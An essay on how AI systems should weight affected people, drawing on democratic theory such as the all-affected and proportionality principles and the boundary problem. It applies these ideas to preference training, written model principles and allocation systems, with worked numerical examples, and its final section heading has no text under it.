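# Weighting people by how much they are affected in decisions made by AI systems

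## What it means to weight people by their stake

Weighting people by their stake means giving more weight, in decisions made for a group, to those who stand to gain or lose more. Democratic theorists have debated the idea for decades. It matters for AI because one system can affect millions of people who want different things from it, and whoever builds the system must settle, on purpose or by default, how much each person counts.

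*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, including whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else. After the company trains the assistant on its customers' ratings, the assistant mentions the grant less often. Most students get slightly better answers, but the low-income students lose advice they needed to work out how to pay for college.

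Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a split of 80% high-income users to 20% low-income ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping the grant information benefits each high-income student by 1 point and harms each low-income student by 10 points. If 100 students vote equally, dropping it wins 80 to 20. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the 80 votes for dropping it total 80 points, the 20 votes against total 200, and the information stays. With an 80/20 split, the two methods give different results whenever a low-income student has more than four times as much at stake as a high-income one.

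### Stake, affected person, non-user, weight

A person's *stake* in a decision is how much the choice between the available options affects that person's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, understand interests as human flourishing, which is broader than money. Strong feelings alone don't create a large stake, so a wealthy student who finds grant notices infuriating still has a small stake in them. A planner may know roughly how much a decision affects each person's interests without knowing which option each person prefers, which is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a vote is still necessary after someone has estimated the stakes. They also attach stakes to pairs of options. For example, a low-income student has a large stake in whether they see the grant information, but almost none in whether it appears at the top or bottom of an answer.

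An *affected person* is anyone whose stake is greater than zero, which includes a lot of people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts everyone an AI system's creation or deployment affects, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder, including the broader public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) also uses "stakeholders" for all affected actors, except the company that controls the system. It leaves out the company, even though the company has its own interests, because the company already decides what the system will look like.

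A *non-user* is an affected person who neither operates the system nor gives it instructions. In the admissions case, non-users include other applicants who compete for the same college places and have never opened the assistant. Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, has long had a similar category called "indirect stakeholders". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes them as the many people a system can affect even though they don't interact with it. Non-users are a slightly wider group because they also include people who have arguably interacted with the system but don't give it instructions, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through a screening model.

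A *weight* is the number, possibly zero, that multiplies a person's vote, ranking, rating or welfare when someone computes the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights in this sense, usually one for each member of the electorate and zero for everyone else.

### A person's welfare and a person's say

A weight can multiply a person's welfare, setting how much their good counts, or it can multiply their say, meaning the vote or rating they use to influence the result. Discussions of AI often conflate the two, although the arithmetic differs.

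If everyone's welfare gets the same weight in the example of the 100 students, dropping the grant information adds 80 points and takes away 200, for a net loss of 120, so the information should stay. The students who lose the most don't need a higher weight, because their losses already enter the sum as large numbers. A designer who adds up welfare should therefore not multiply it by stakes as well, since that would count the stakes twice and turn a loss of 10 into 100. Votes do need weights to reflect stakes, because a vote records only which option someone prefers.

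Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep separate symbols for the two. In their model, total welfare is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N,

where U_n is the welfare that person n gets from the deployed system and w_n is the weight on it. A second set of numbers, λ₁ to λ_N, governs say. In the simplest rule they study, λ_n is the probability that the system follows person n's preferences. They prove that no choice of λ is safe in general. Unless the welfare weights all fall on a single person, there is always some population for which the rule achieves as tiny a fraction of the attainable welfare as one cares to name. The bad case has the shape of the admissions example: a small group with a very strong preference faces a large majority with a weak preference the other way.

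It is unclear how common that shape is. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find it in any of their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and the rule lost only a limited share of welfare on them. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strong they were. These results are only somewhat reassuring, because the researchers inferred preferences from participants' choices between options, and how strongly someone prefers an option is weak evidence of how much it affects that person's life.

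People's welfare can count in a decision even when they have no say in it, as with small children, who cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply a more basic principle to such cases, that everyone's interests should have effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People then represent themselves where they can, and trustees act for those who cannot. The law can also require a decision-maker to review how a decision affects people without giving them a vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, class this as a weaker, passive form of influence. People can also have a say in decisions that may not affect them. For example, a contractor who rates chatbot answers for pay has a say over a product they may never use.

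### Four places where an AI system weights people

The first place is the pool of raters behind *preference training*, which means training a model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A separate reward model learns to give every answer a score u, chosen so that the scores predict the picks. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

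e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near-certainty. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model never learns who made which judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters differ, it orders answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting ranks each answer by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. Their raters always pick the answer they like better, so someone who cares slightly and someone whose education depends on it leave identical labels. A rater's weight is in effect that rater's share of the labels. Developers set these weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues put it, "implicitly through who enters the labeling pool". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative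 group of contractors follows an accidental aggregation rule and not society's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds the risk that averaging smooths away rare but important preferences, which would include the preference for the grant information.

Written principles are the second place where weights can enter. Some developers write a document describing how a model should behave and use it in training. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A sentence in such a document about whose interests a model should consider works as a weight, even if it contains no number.

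Some systems allocate scarce things, such as donor kidneys or surplus food. Their designers can ask the parties involved to rank the possible recipients, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. The rule's weights are numbers, so a designer can count a recipient organisation's ranking twice as much as a donor's, publish that weight and defend it.

The fourth place is the model's own judgement during a conversation or task. A model that helps a manager plan layoffs has to trade some people's interests against others', often with no rule that fits. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, which leaves much of this weighing to the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reports a direct measurement in which Llama models ranked five groups with an interest in a decision, including shareholders, customers and employees.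 The base model favoured shareholders. The version with alignment training reversed the order but did not weight the five groups any more equally.

People could also be weighted at places other than these four. Bachmann and colleagues identify eight points where collective input could enter, starting with the decision whether to build the system at all, and they expect that different stages may call for different weights. Deciding who sets those weights is another collective decision, which they would give to something like a deliberative council. The places also affect one another, because raters and written principles both shape the judgement a model later exercises alone.

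### From a Roman guardianship rule to the all-affected principle

The idea that a decision belongs to the people it affects began in Roman private law. Under a law issued by the emperor Justinian in 531, when a ward had several guardians, all of them had to consent before the shared guardianship could end, because "what touches all similarly must be approved by all." "All" meant a few people who already held a legal role. Medieval lawyers applied the maxim to public affairs, including emergency taxation in England. The English jurist Bracton left out the word "similarly" and required only that everyone concerned be summoned to a hearing. His version let people be heard but not block the decision, and it could cover people whom the decision affected unequally.

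Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) recounts how the maxim moved into democratic theory over the last several decades. Its modern form, the *all-affected principle*, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray note that many scholars credit the contemporary usage to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences. Zoning and schooling affect different residents of the same city, so the electorate might have to change from one question to the next. People who pay more tax might claim more voice. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the expansive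 reading and argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to those whom a decision binds, typically the people who must obey a state's laws. This includes fewer people. Warren objects that it offers little when the effects that matter cross borders or come from bodies other than states. Many contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the all-affected principle to companies, charities and other private organisations, and on that reading it also covers an AI developer's decisions.

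### From who has a say to how much

The all-affected principle determines only whether each person is included in a decision. Fung and Gray describe two ways to then distribute influence. Everyone whose interests the decision affects beyond some threshold could get one equal vote, or each person's influence could rise with how much the decision affects them. The second is the *proportionality principle*, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey state as follows: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." This principle determines both who gets power and how much, because someone with no stake gets none and anyone with a positive stake gets some. It gives people equal votes when their stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is a reasonable assumption for national elections. They defend the principle mainly by appeal to equal respect and autonomy.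 They do not insist on exact proportionality, but they consider it essential that power rises with stakes.

Some familiar institutions already work roughly like this. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and parent–teacher associations admit only the parents and teachers of one school. Warren ties the strength of a person's claim to inclusion to how much a decision affects their fundamental interests, and points to entitlements such as schooling for school-age children and cancer treatment for people with cancer. Voting theory, however, usually starts by treating all voters alike. Under anonymity, one of its most basic requirements, a rule cannot take account of who cast which vote, so it cannot weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that this requirement suits AI systems, partly because it excludes such weights and partly because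 a system that ignores everybody satisfies it.

Proportionality to stakes differs from proportional representation, the electoral system in which a party's share of the seats matches its share of the votes. Proportional representation goes by head count, and versions of it exist for AI. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of group fairness under which x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses requiring a model to reproduce the preferences of different groups in proportion to their share of the population. In the admissions example, a head-count rule would give the low-income students 20% of the influence, while proportionality to stakes would give them 200 points out of 280, or about 71%. The two shares are equal only if the average stake is the same in both groups.

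## Deciding whether unequal weights are fair

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that giving a fifth of the students 71% of the influence can be fairer than giving all of them equal votes, although it will look unfair to anyone who believes in "one person, one vote". Their reasons are the same ones that make equal votes attractive. They appeal to respect, autonomy and a theorem about the results of weighted voting. Respect and autonomy matter most here because, like the charge of unfairness, they concern how a procedure treats people.

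### Equal respect and autonomy

The argument from respect starts from the premise that people who share institutions owe each other equal respect, so those institutions should give equal consideration to everyone's interests. Most defenders of equal votes accept this. Equal consideration is usually taken to require equal power, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it does so only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal power lets people with little to lose overrule people with a lot to lose, which is disrespectful to those overruled. In the admissions example, equal votes leave the low-income students' larger stakes "buried under lesser stakes".

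They were criticizing the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who had argued in 1995 that equal consideration requires equal power over matters people can only settle collectively. Christiano's later position is close to theirs. In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), he treats equal power as a special case of a more general principle that people should have a say in proportion to their legitimate stakes.

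According to the argument from autonomy, a person is more autonomous if she makes the decisions that concern only her. By extension, when a decision affects several people, giving most of the power to those most affected gives people more control over their own lives. Giving everybody an equal say in everything would make people equally autonomous, but only at a low level, because each person would be subject to everyone else's decisions on every question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that a state that settled every local question by national vote would respect all its citizens equally, but not very much.

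Autonomy is a weaker argument for weighting in large groups. A student who is one voter among a million has practically no control over the result, whether her vote counts for 1 or for 10. Weighting would increase the power of low-income students as a group, which has some value, but it wouldn't let each of them run her own life. For a system with millions of users, the case for weighting has to rest mainly on the argument from respect.

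### Why equal votes are often right anyway

Christiano, like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, argues that votes in elections should be equal because voters have roughly equal stakes. He assumes that differences in their stakes on single issues cancel out across all issues.

Equal votes can also produce results that reflect people's stakes. Christiano points out that people put more effort into the issues that matter most to them and can trade support on one issue for support on another. Abstention has a similar effect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 40% minority with high stakes and a 60% majority with low stakes. If everyone votes, the minority loses, but if more than a third of the majority abstains, the minority wins.

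These mechanisms are mostly missing when a developer collects ratings to train a model. Paid raters compare the answers they are given and can't trade a vote about grant information for a vote about something else. Raters with little at stake still take part, because rating is their job. Equal weights for raters therefore lack some of the justification they have in an election.

Another possible defence of equal votes is that everyone has the same stake in co-authoring the rules they live under. Li (2022) defends equal suffrage in roughly this way, treating people's interest in equal authorship as part of what equal citizenship means. This is a good argument for equal votes on a country's basic laws, and perhaps on the basic rules of an AI system that a whole population depends on. It is harder to see why anyone needs an equal part in writing the rules for how a college-admissions assistant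 orders its advice.

Bengtson (2022), in *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, argues that the reasons behind the most prominent views on democratic inclusion can't robustly justify one person, one vote. If that is right, rejecting the all-affected principle is not enough to make the case for equal weights.

### Individual rights and local government

Philosophers often describe individual rights as limits on democracy, needed to stop majorities from oppressing people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive rights and democracy from the same principle, that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. If only one person has a stake, she gets all the power. Others should therefore not get to vote on what she thinks, where she lives or whether anyone may beat her. Once her actions affect others, as with pollution or crime, they have stakes too, and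 her right to decide alone shrinks accordingly.

The same principle supports local government, since decisions that affect one area should belong to the people who live there. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think strict equality of power has trouble explaining this. If democracy simply meant equal power for all citizens, every citizen in the world would vote on every important electoral decision. They think their own principle also calls for some kind of world government, though, because many issues now have worldwide consequences.

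Deriving rights from people's stakes depends on which interests count. Suppose a man is deeply upset by what his neighbour reads. If his distress gives him a stake, what she reads is no longer hers alone to decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey exclude such cases by denying that strong feelings are enough, and Christiano does so by counting only "legitimate" stakes. Both moves are reasonable, but they require someone to decide which interests are legitimate before anyone can calculate a weight.

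This reasoning suggests that an AI system should check whether a decision has to be collective. If the admissions assistant can ask each student whether they want information about grants, it doesn't have to weigh the 80 against the 20. Weights are for decisions that can't be left to each person, such as setting a default that applies before anyone has been able to choose, or allocating something scarce.

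### Mill's plural voting

The best-known proposal for unequal votes was based on competence instead. Turner's *What justifies electoral voice?* recounts that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class, but still exclude people who could not read or do arithmetic, paid no tax or could not support themselves. He also wanted to give extra votes to the better educated, because he thought they would use them more competently.

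Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this scheme unacceptable. Knowing more than other people does not give anyone a right to represent their interests. An expert may be better at judging whether a policy will achieve its aim, but may not understand what other people need or be inclined to pursue it. Experts can still have plenty of influence by giving good reasons, because the people they persuade will vote accordingly.

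Extra votes for good moral judgement are also hard to justify because such judgement is very hard to measure in a way everyone could accept, and a publicly low score would hurt people's interest in having others recognise them as moral agents. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore allow only a threshold, such as a voting age, and treat everyone above it alike. An age limit doesn't stigmatise children, since nearly everyone passes it eventually.

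They make one exception, which is that giving more power to the better informed may be acceptable when everybody has the same interests and people differ only in what they know. This is useful for preference training, where developers often have reason to rely on specialists. Patients and doctors all want the stated dose of a drug to be correct, so a developer could reasonably give doctors' labels more weight on that question. The exception doesn't cover whether a patient should accept more pain in exchange for a clearer head, because patients disagree about that and bear the consequences.

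### Three people and three decisions

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use an example to compare equal votes with votes weighted by stake. Three people, A, B and C, vote on three proposals, X, Y and Z. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Angell and Huseby assume only that the most affected person has more at stake than the other two combined. The numbers in brackets are invented, with 10 for a large stake and 1 for a small one.

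| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| C | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |
| Equal votes | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Votes weighted by stake | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 |

All three proposals fail with equal votes. Angell and Huseby weight each vote by dividing the voter's stake in the decision by the sum of everyone's stakes in it. A's share of the power over X is 10 / (10 + 1 + 1), or about 83%, so X passes. Y and Z pass for the same reason.

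With these numbers, the weighted result is better for everyone. When all three proposals pass, each person gains 10 points from one and loses 1 point from each of the others, for a net gain of 8. Under equal votes, each person gains nothing. People in this position would have good reason to agree in advance to unequal weights, even though each of them would then be outvoted on two of the three proposals.

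The outcome in this example depends on how concentrated the stakes are. If A had only 1.5 points at stake in X, A's share would be about 43% and X would fail under both methods. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that real cases will often be less tidy. They claim only that weighting raises people's chances of getting the results they want in the decisions that affect them most.

Under their *independent proportionality criterion*, a person's voting weight on a decision depends only on how much that decision affects her interests, relative to its effects on other people, and not on her weight in any other decision. How much it affects her depends on how many of her interests it touches, how important they are to her, and how far it advances or damages them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow extra weight for being badly off, but this criterion does not.

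Angell and Huseby base the criterion on autonomy, but they do not want to maximise total autonomy. Doing so could justify taking votes from a few people to give many others more control. They reject that trade because people have equal moral worth. They also assume the all-affected principle without defending it, so the example is most persuasive to people who already think that being affected by a decision is what entitles someone to a say.

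### An equal total of voting power

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) start from a different ideal, that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Dual citizens pose a problem for this ideal because they vote in two countries while most people vote in one. Goodin and Tanasoca accept that people should vote wherever they have interests, but deny that having more interests should bring more voting power. On their view, each person should get the same fixed amount of voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby call this the *equal quantum criterion*.

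In the example of A, B and C, both criteria give the same results, because each person has 12 points at stake in total and would spend ten-twelfths of their voting power on the proposal they care about. The criteria give different results when some people have stakes in more decisions than others. Suppose Dana and Eli each have 10 points at stake in a hospital's scheduling system, and Eli also has 10 in a housing decision and 10 in a benefits decision. Dana can spend her whole vote on the hospital. If Eli divides his vote in proportion to his stakes, he can spend only a third of it there, so Dana outweighs him three to one on a question that matters equally to both. A person who depends on several public services would have less say in each of them.

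Angell and Huseby's own objection uses the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. They have equally autonomous lives, but Albert's vote gives him more power over the world because France, a nuclear power, has more influence than Sweden. Both then fall in love with people in Australia and acquire a stake in its border controls and its laws on dual citizenship. To equalise their power over the world, Australia would have to count Albert's vote for less than Brita's. Albert would then have less say over his own life because of French influence that had never given him more control over it. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism", which means equalising a resource for its own sake, whatever its effect on people's lives. They admit the example is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca give no clear account of how to measure a state's power.

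A defender of equal totals could stop adjusting for the power of each country and give everyone one vote to divide as they like. This would treat Albert and Brita equally in Australia. Eli would still have less say than Dana, though, so the change resolves the example but not the underlying problem.

Goodin and Tanasoca also compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which other people shouldn't have to pay for. Angell and Huseby reply that one person's say in a decision takes nothing away from people the decision doesn't affect. The comparison seems fair for someone who has bought shares in twenty companies and wants a vote in each, but much less so for Eli, who didn't choose to need a hospital, a home and benefits.

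The best argument for giving everyone the same total number of votes is practical. Nobody has to collect intrusive data about people's lives, because people show what matters to them by how they divide their votes. Angell and Huseby set this argument aside because Goodin and Tanasoca present equal totals as the ideal, not as a compromise. But it matters to someone building an AI system, who needs a workable method more than an ideal. They could give each participant 100 points to divide among twenty questions about how the system should behave. However, people with little at stake in any of the questions would get the same 100 points as everyone else. Their choices would show which questions matter most to each person, but not whether the questions matter more to one person than to another.

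### Do unequal votes create superiors and inferiors?

Relational egalitarians hold that equality is about how people stand towards one another, as well as what each of them has. Two prominent ones, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, object to unequal voting weights because such weights would make relations between citizens unequal. This objection applies whatever the weights are based on, so even a perfect measure of stakes would not answer it.

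Kolodny develops the underlying theory in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Sharp explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023) that, on this theory, each person has a claim not to be set beneath another in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Not every disparity violates that claim, because "tempering factors" can make one less objectionable or harmless. For example, a disparity may cover only a narrow range of matters, or people may be able to avoid it without giving anything up. People can't avoid the state, but its power is less objectionable if impersonal reasons justify an office, if officials have no more discretion than those reasons require, and if everyone subject to the power has an equal opportunity to influence its use.

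In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, Bengtson (2020) replies that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just by relational egalitarian standards. In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff describes an ideal of equal status that permits unequal power as long as the justification for it is compatible with people's basic moral equality. Mill's scheme has trouble meeting that condition because it rates some people's judgement above others', whereas a weight based on stakes implies only that a decision will affect one person more than another.

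In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero proposes giving people unequal votes to equalize their political power overall. He argues that voters in today's democracies have very unequal power, since some have far more money, status or influence over what others believe. Even their formal votes are unequal. Vermont, with 650,000 people, and California, with about 40 million, each elect two US senators, so Vermont has roughly 62 times as many senators per resident. Guerrero would give everyone a power score and weight votes inversely to it. In one version, the most powerful hundredth of the population would get votes worth 1 unit and the least powerful hundredth would get votes worth 100. However, the method ranks every citizen, which could create a hierarchy of its own.

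An AI system could weight people without giving them any lasting rank by estimating what each person has at stake in a decision, weighting their input accordingly, and recalculating the weights for the next decision. Whether Kolodny's objection still applies depends on who the supposed superiors are.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so the AI system can't be anyone's superior. The people with larger weights are more plausible candidates for superiors. On Kolodny's view, one member of a group is in a way inferior to another who has more power over others in the group, even if neither has power over the other. In that sense, a student whose vote counts for 10 has more power than a student whose vote counts for 1. But the disparity covers a single question,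 rests on an impersonal reason, and may be reversed on the next question, as it is for A, B and C. These are strong tempering factors, so the objection has little force against such a system.

The objection to unequal weights is stronger if the same people keep getting the larger ones. A thousand separate decisions can rank one group above another if they all favour it, so a developer would need to add up weights across decisions as well as check them one at a time. Labelling a group with a lower weight can also express contempt. Kolodny imagines a society that punishes assaults on White people more severely than assaults on Black people, with the same deterrent effect. Neither group gains power over the other, but the law shows less regard for Black people. A published table that permanently set one group's votes at a fifth of another's could do the same, even if the ratio came from an honest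 estimate of average stakes.

The remaining candidates are the people who run the system. Kolodny objects that behind the state's robes and badges there are just other people with vastly superior power. An AI system also has people behind it, the employees and owners of a company, who choose the weights. This version of the objection applies just as much if they choose equal weights. Kolodny's remedy is to give everyone subject to a power equal influence over those who control it, so that the inequality between them matters less. For an AI system, that would mean giving people equal votes on the weighting rule, even though the rule then gives them unequal votes on the decisions it covers.

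Sharp doubts that equal influence achieves much on its own, since a bondsman who helps a million others choose their next master is still in bondage. Kolodny also relies on other factors, and Sharp notes that Kolodny leaves open whether these could be enough without democracy. A company that won't hold votes could at least publish its reasons for the weights and give its staff no freedom to depart from those weights. Sharp's more basic criticism is that Kolodny never explains which human interest the claim against inferiority protects. Readers who share that doubt will give the objection less weight and worry mainly about the harm hierarchies do.

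### When to keep equal weights and when to depart from them

Together these positions give a workable test. If a decision affects only one person, that person should make it. Equal weights are better when stakes are roughly equal, when differences even out over many decisions and people can shift their effort to the ones that matter most to them, or when choosing the weighting rule itself. Unequal weights are justified when a majority with little at stake could impose a large loss on a minority and the evidence for that difference in stakes is good enough to defend in public. Better judgement is a reason for extra weight only if everyone wants the same outcome.

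If the majority and the minority each vote as a bloc, weighting changes the result only when the minority's average stake is high enough to outweigh the majority's greater numbers. In an 80–20 split, the majority is four times as large, so the minority must have more than four times as much at stake per person. The threshold is 1.5 times for a 60–40 split and 19 times for a 95–5 split. A developer facing an 80–20 split doesn't need precise estimates if the minority plausibly has twenty times as much at stake per person. If the estimates range from three to five times, the developer can't tell which side should win, and equal weights are easier to defend.

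People with small stakes may also be entitled to some minimum. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, distinguish the view that everyone should have an equal say from the view that everyone should have *enough* of one. A minimum voting weight is one way to give everyone enough, but it can defeat the purpose of weighting by stake. If a million barely affected people each get a minimum weight of 0.01 and 100 strongly affected people each get a weight of 10, the first group has 10,000 votes and the second has only 1,000. For very large groups, a chance to be heard and to get an answer is a safer minimum than a guaranteed share of the vote.

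## Deciding who is affected before anything is decided

A weighting rule, equal or unequal, needs a list of people to apply to. Using the all-affected principle to write that list raises two problems. The first is a *circularity*: who is affected depends on which options are considered and which one is chosen, so the list seems to require a decision that nobody has made yet. The second is a *regress*: deciding who is affected itself affects people, so that decision seems to need its own list, and so on. Political theorists call both the "boundary problem" and often conflate them. It helps to separate them because a better definition of "affected" removes most of the circularity, but the regress remains, since no definition settles who should apply it when people disagree.

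### The circularity

Goodin (2007) gives the standard statement of the circularity in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. The usual reading of the all-affected principle gives a say to the people a decision actually affects. Goodin calls this reading incoherent, because nobody can know who those people are until someone has made the decision. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) gives the example of a choice between one option that would change only A's situation and another that would change only B's. If the first option wins, only A was entitled to vote, and if the second wins, only B was.

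The problem is worse when the list of voters also influences the result, because it can then be impossible to draw up a list that matches the people the decision affects. Suppose a navigation app has to divert traffic from a closed road down either Ash Street or Birch Street, and the residents of each street want it to go down the other. If only Ash Street votes, the traffic goes down Birch Street, whose residents had no vote. If only Birch Street votes, the reverse happens. If both vote, the residents of the street that avoids the traffic were not entitled to a vote, because the decision did not affect them.

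We can avoid this problem by comparing the options with each other, regardless of which one wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake relative to a pair of options. The residents of both streets therefore have a large stake in the choice between Ash and Birch whatever the outcome, and this is clear before the vote. Lagerspetz shares the intuition that A and B both have interests at stake whichever option wins. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends an "actually affected" reading against Goodin, but he too has to ask which set of options the principle should use. That question is difficult, and it leads Goodin to a much longer list.

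### Actually, probably or possibly affected

Angell and Huseby distinguish three readings of the principle, on which people get a say if they are actually, probably or possibly affected. Lagerspetz adopts the middle reading and includes competent adults whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. On this reading, a planner should estimate how likely an option is to harm someone *if it is chosen*, and leave out how likely it is to be chosen. Otherwise the circularity returns. If Ash Street has more residents than Birch Street, it will probably win the vote and escape the traffic. Its residents are then unlikely to be affected, so they lose their say and Birch Street wins the vote instead.

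The likelihood of an effect also has to be combined with its size. A threshold based on probability alone would exclude someone with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points and include someone with a 90% chance of losing 1 point, even though the first person's expected loss is 10 points and the second's is only 0.9.

Goodin prefers "possibly affected", which includes everyone whose position at least one possible outcome would change from the status quo. The possible outcomes depend on which options someone puts on the agenda, and leaving an option off can affect people as much as voting it down. The people whom the missing option would have helped therefore have a claim to help set the agenda. Almost anything could go on an agenda because, as Lagerspetz puts it, any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another. Everyone is therefore possibly affected by every decision. Goodin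 accepts this and concludes that in principle the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

In the admissions example, the developer asks whether its assistant should mention the Pell Grant, a question in which only students who might use the assistant seem to have a stake. The developer could instead have spent the same money translating the assistant into Spanish, building a tool for apprenticeships, or cutting the assistant's price. Each of these realistic options would give more people a stake.

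*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) offers a middle reading that includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This limits the agenda, since a town council, for example, can't launch a nuclear war. The reading works well for an AI system with a narrow job. A hospital's scheduling software can change who gets which appointment and little else, so the people to include are patients, staff and those who depend on them. The reading narrows the group much less for a company that trains a general-purpose model, because the company has the authority and capacity to do so many things.

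Goodin doesn't think a global electorate for every decision is feasible, so he suggests approximating that ideal, for instance through international law that would compensate people for damage to their interests. Lagerspetz objects that nobody can approximate an ideal without a way to measure distance from it. If all of humanity can't decide a local matter, it doesn't follow that a nation should decide it rather than a village, even though a nation is closer in size to humanity. He also points out that people turned to the all-affected principle to find out where boundaries should go, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries.

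Stakes supply part of the measure that Lagerspetz finds missing, because we can calculate what share of the total stake belongs to people on the list. In the example of the 100 students, a list with only the 80 high-income students contains 80% of the people but covers only 80 of the 280 points at stake, or 29%. If the residents of a village hold nearly all of the stake in its bus timetable, extending the vote to the whole nation adds almost nothing to the share covered.

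### Does it hurt to include too many people?

Goodin argues that even if unaffected people can vote, the affected people will still decide. If people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz tests this on a case in which a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others can also vote. He replies that unaffected people often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or preferences about how other people should live, rather than at random.

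Goodin's argument has a problem even if he is right about how people vote. If a million unaffected people each vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides is typically around 1,000 votes, so 1,000 affected people who all want the same thing will still lose about one time in six. If 50.1% of the million vote against them, they face a margin of 2,000 votes and lose.

This matters for preference training, where the harm from adding raters is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer invites a million users to rate answers about dialysis, and only 1,000 of them are on dialysis. This is Lagerspetz's case, and it shows why equal votes require an accurate list of who is affected. Votes weighted by stake depend less on that list, because people with nothing at stake get a weight of zero.

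### The regress

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that the all-affected principle proposes something logically impossible. Before the affected people can vote on an issue, somebody has to decide who they are. That decision will shape the later one, so presumably the people it affects should make it too, which leads to what Whelan called "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible".

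In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) thinks this passage begs the question because Whelan assumes that a vote has to determine who is affected. Arrhenius thinks the answer depends on a theory of people's interests and an analysis of how each option would affect those interests. He compares this with utilitarianism, under which people should maximise well-being but don't have to work out what well-being is by maximising it. He adds in a note that even if Whelan were right to demand a vote, the regress would have an obvious end, when everybody is included.

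Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, split the regress into two claims. The first is that a decision is democratic only if people democratically chose the rules for making it, including the rules about who votes, and the rules for choosing those rules, and so on without end. The second is that an infinite series of democratic decisions is impossible. They accept the second claim but reject the first, because standard definitions of democracy contain no such requirement. A unanimous vote after a fair debate is still democratic even if the rule that guaranteed the debate came from a monarch about to resign. The requirement would also mean that nobody has ever made a democratic decision, or ever could, since every existing democracy has undemocratic origins.

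These replies refute the claim that democracy is impossible, and they show that a developer doesn't need to hold a vote on who gets to vote. They are less helpful to someone who has to list the people affected. Arrhenius himself distinguishes democracy as an ideal for judging procedures from democracy as a practical way to make decisions. Who is affected may be a question of fact, but people disagree about facts, and the system still has to use someone's answer.

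### A list that votes on its own membership

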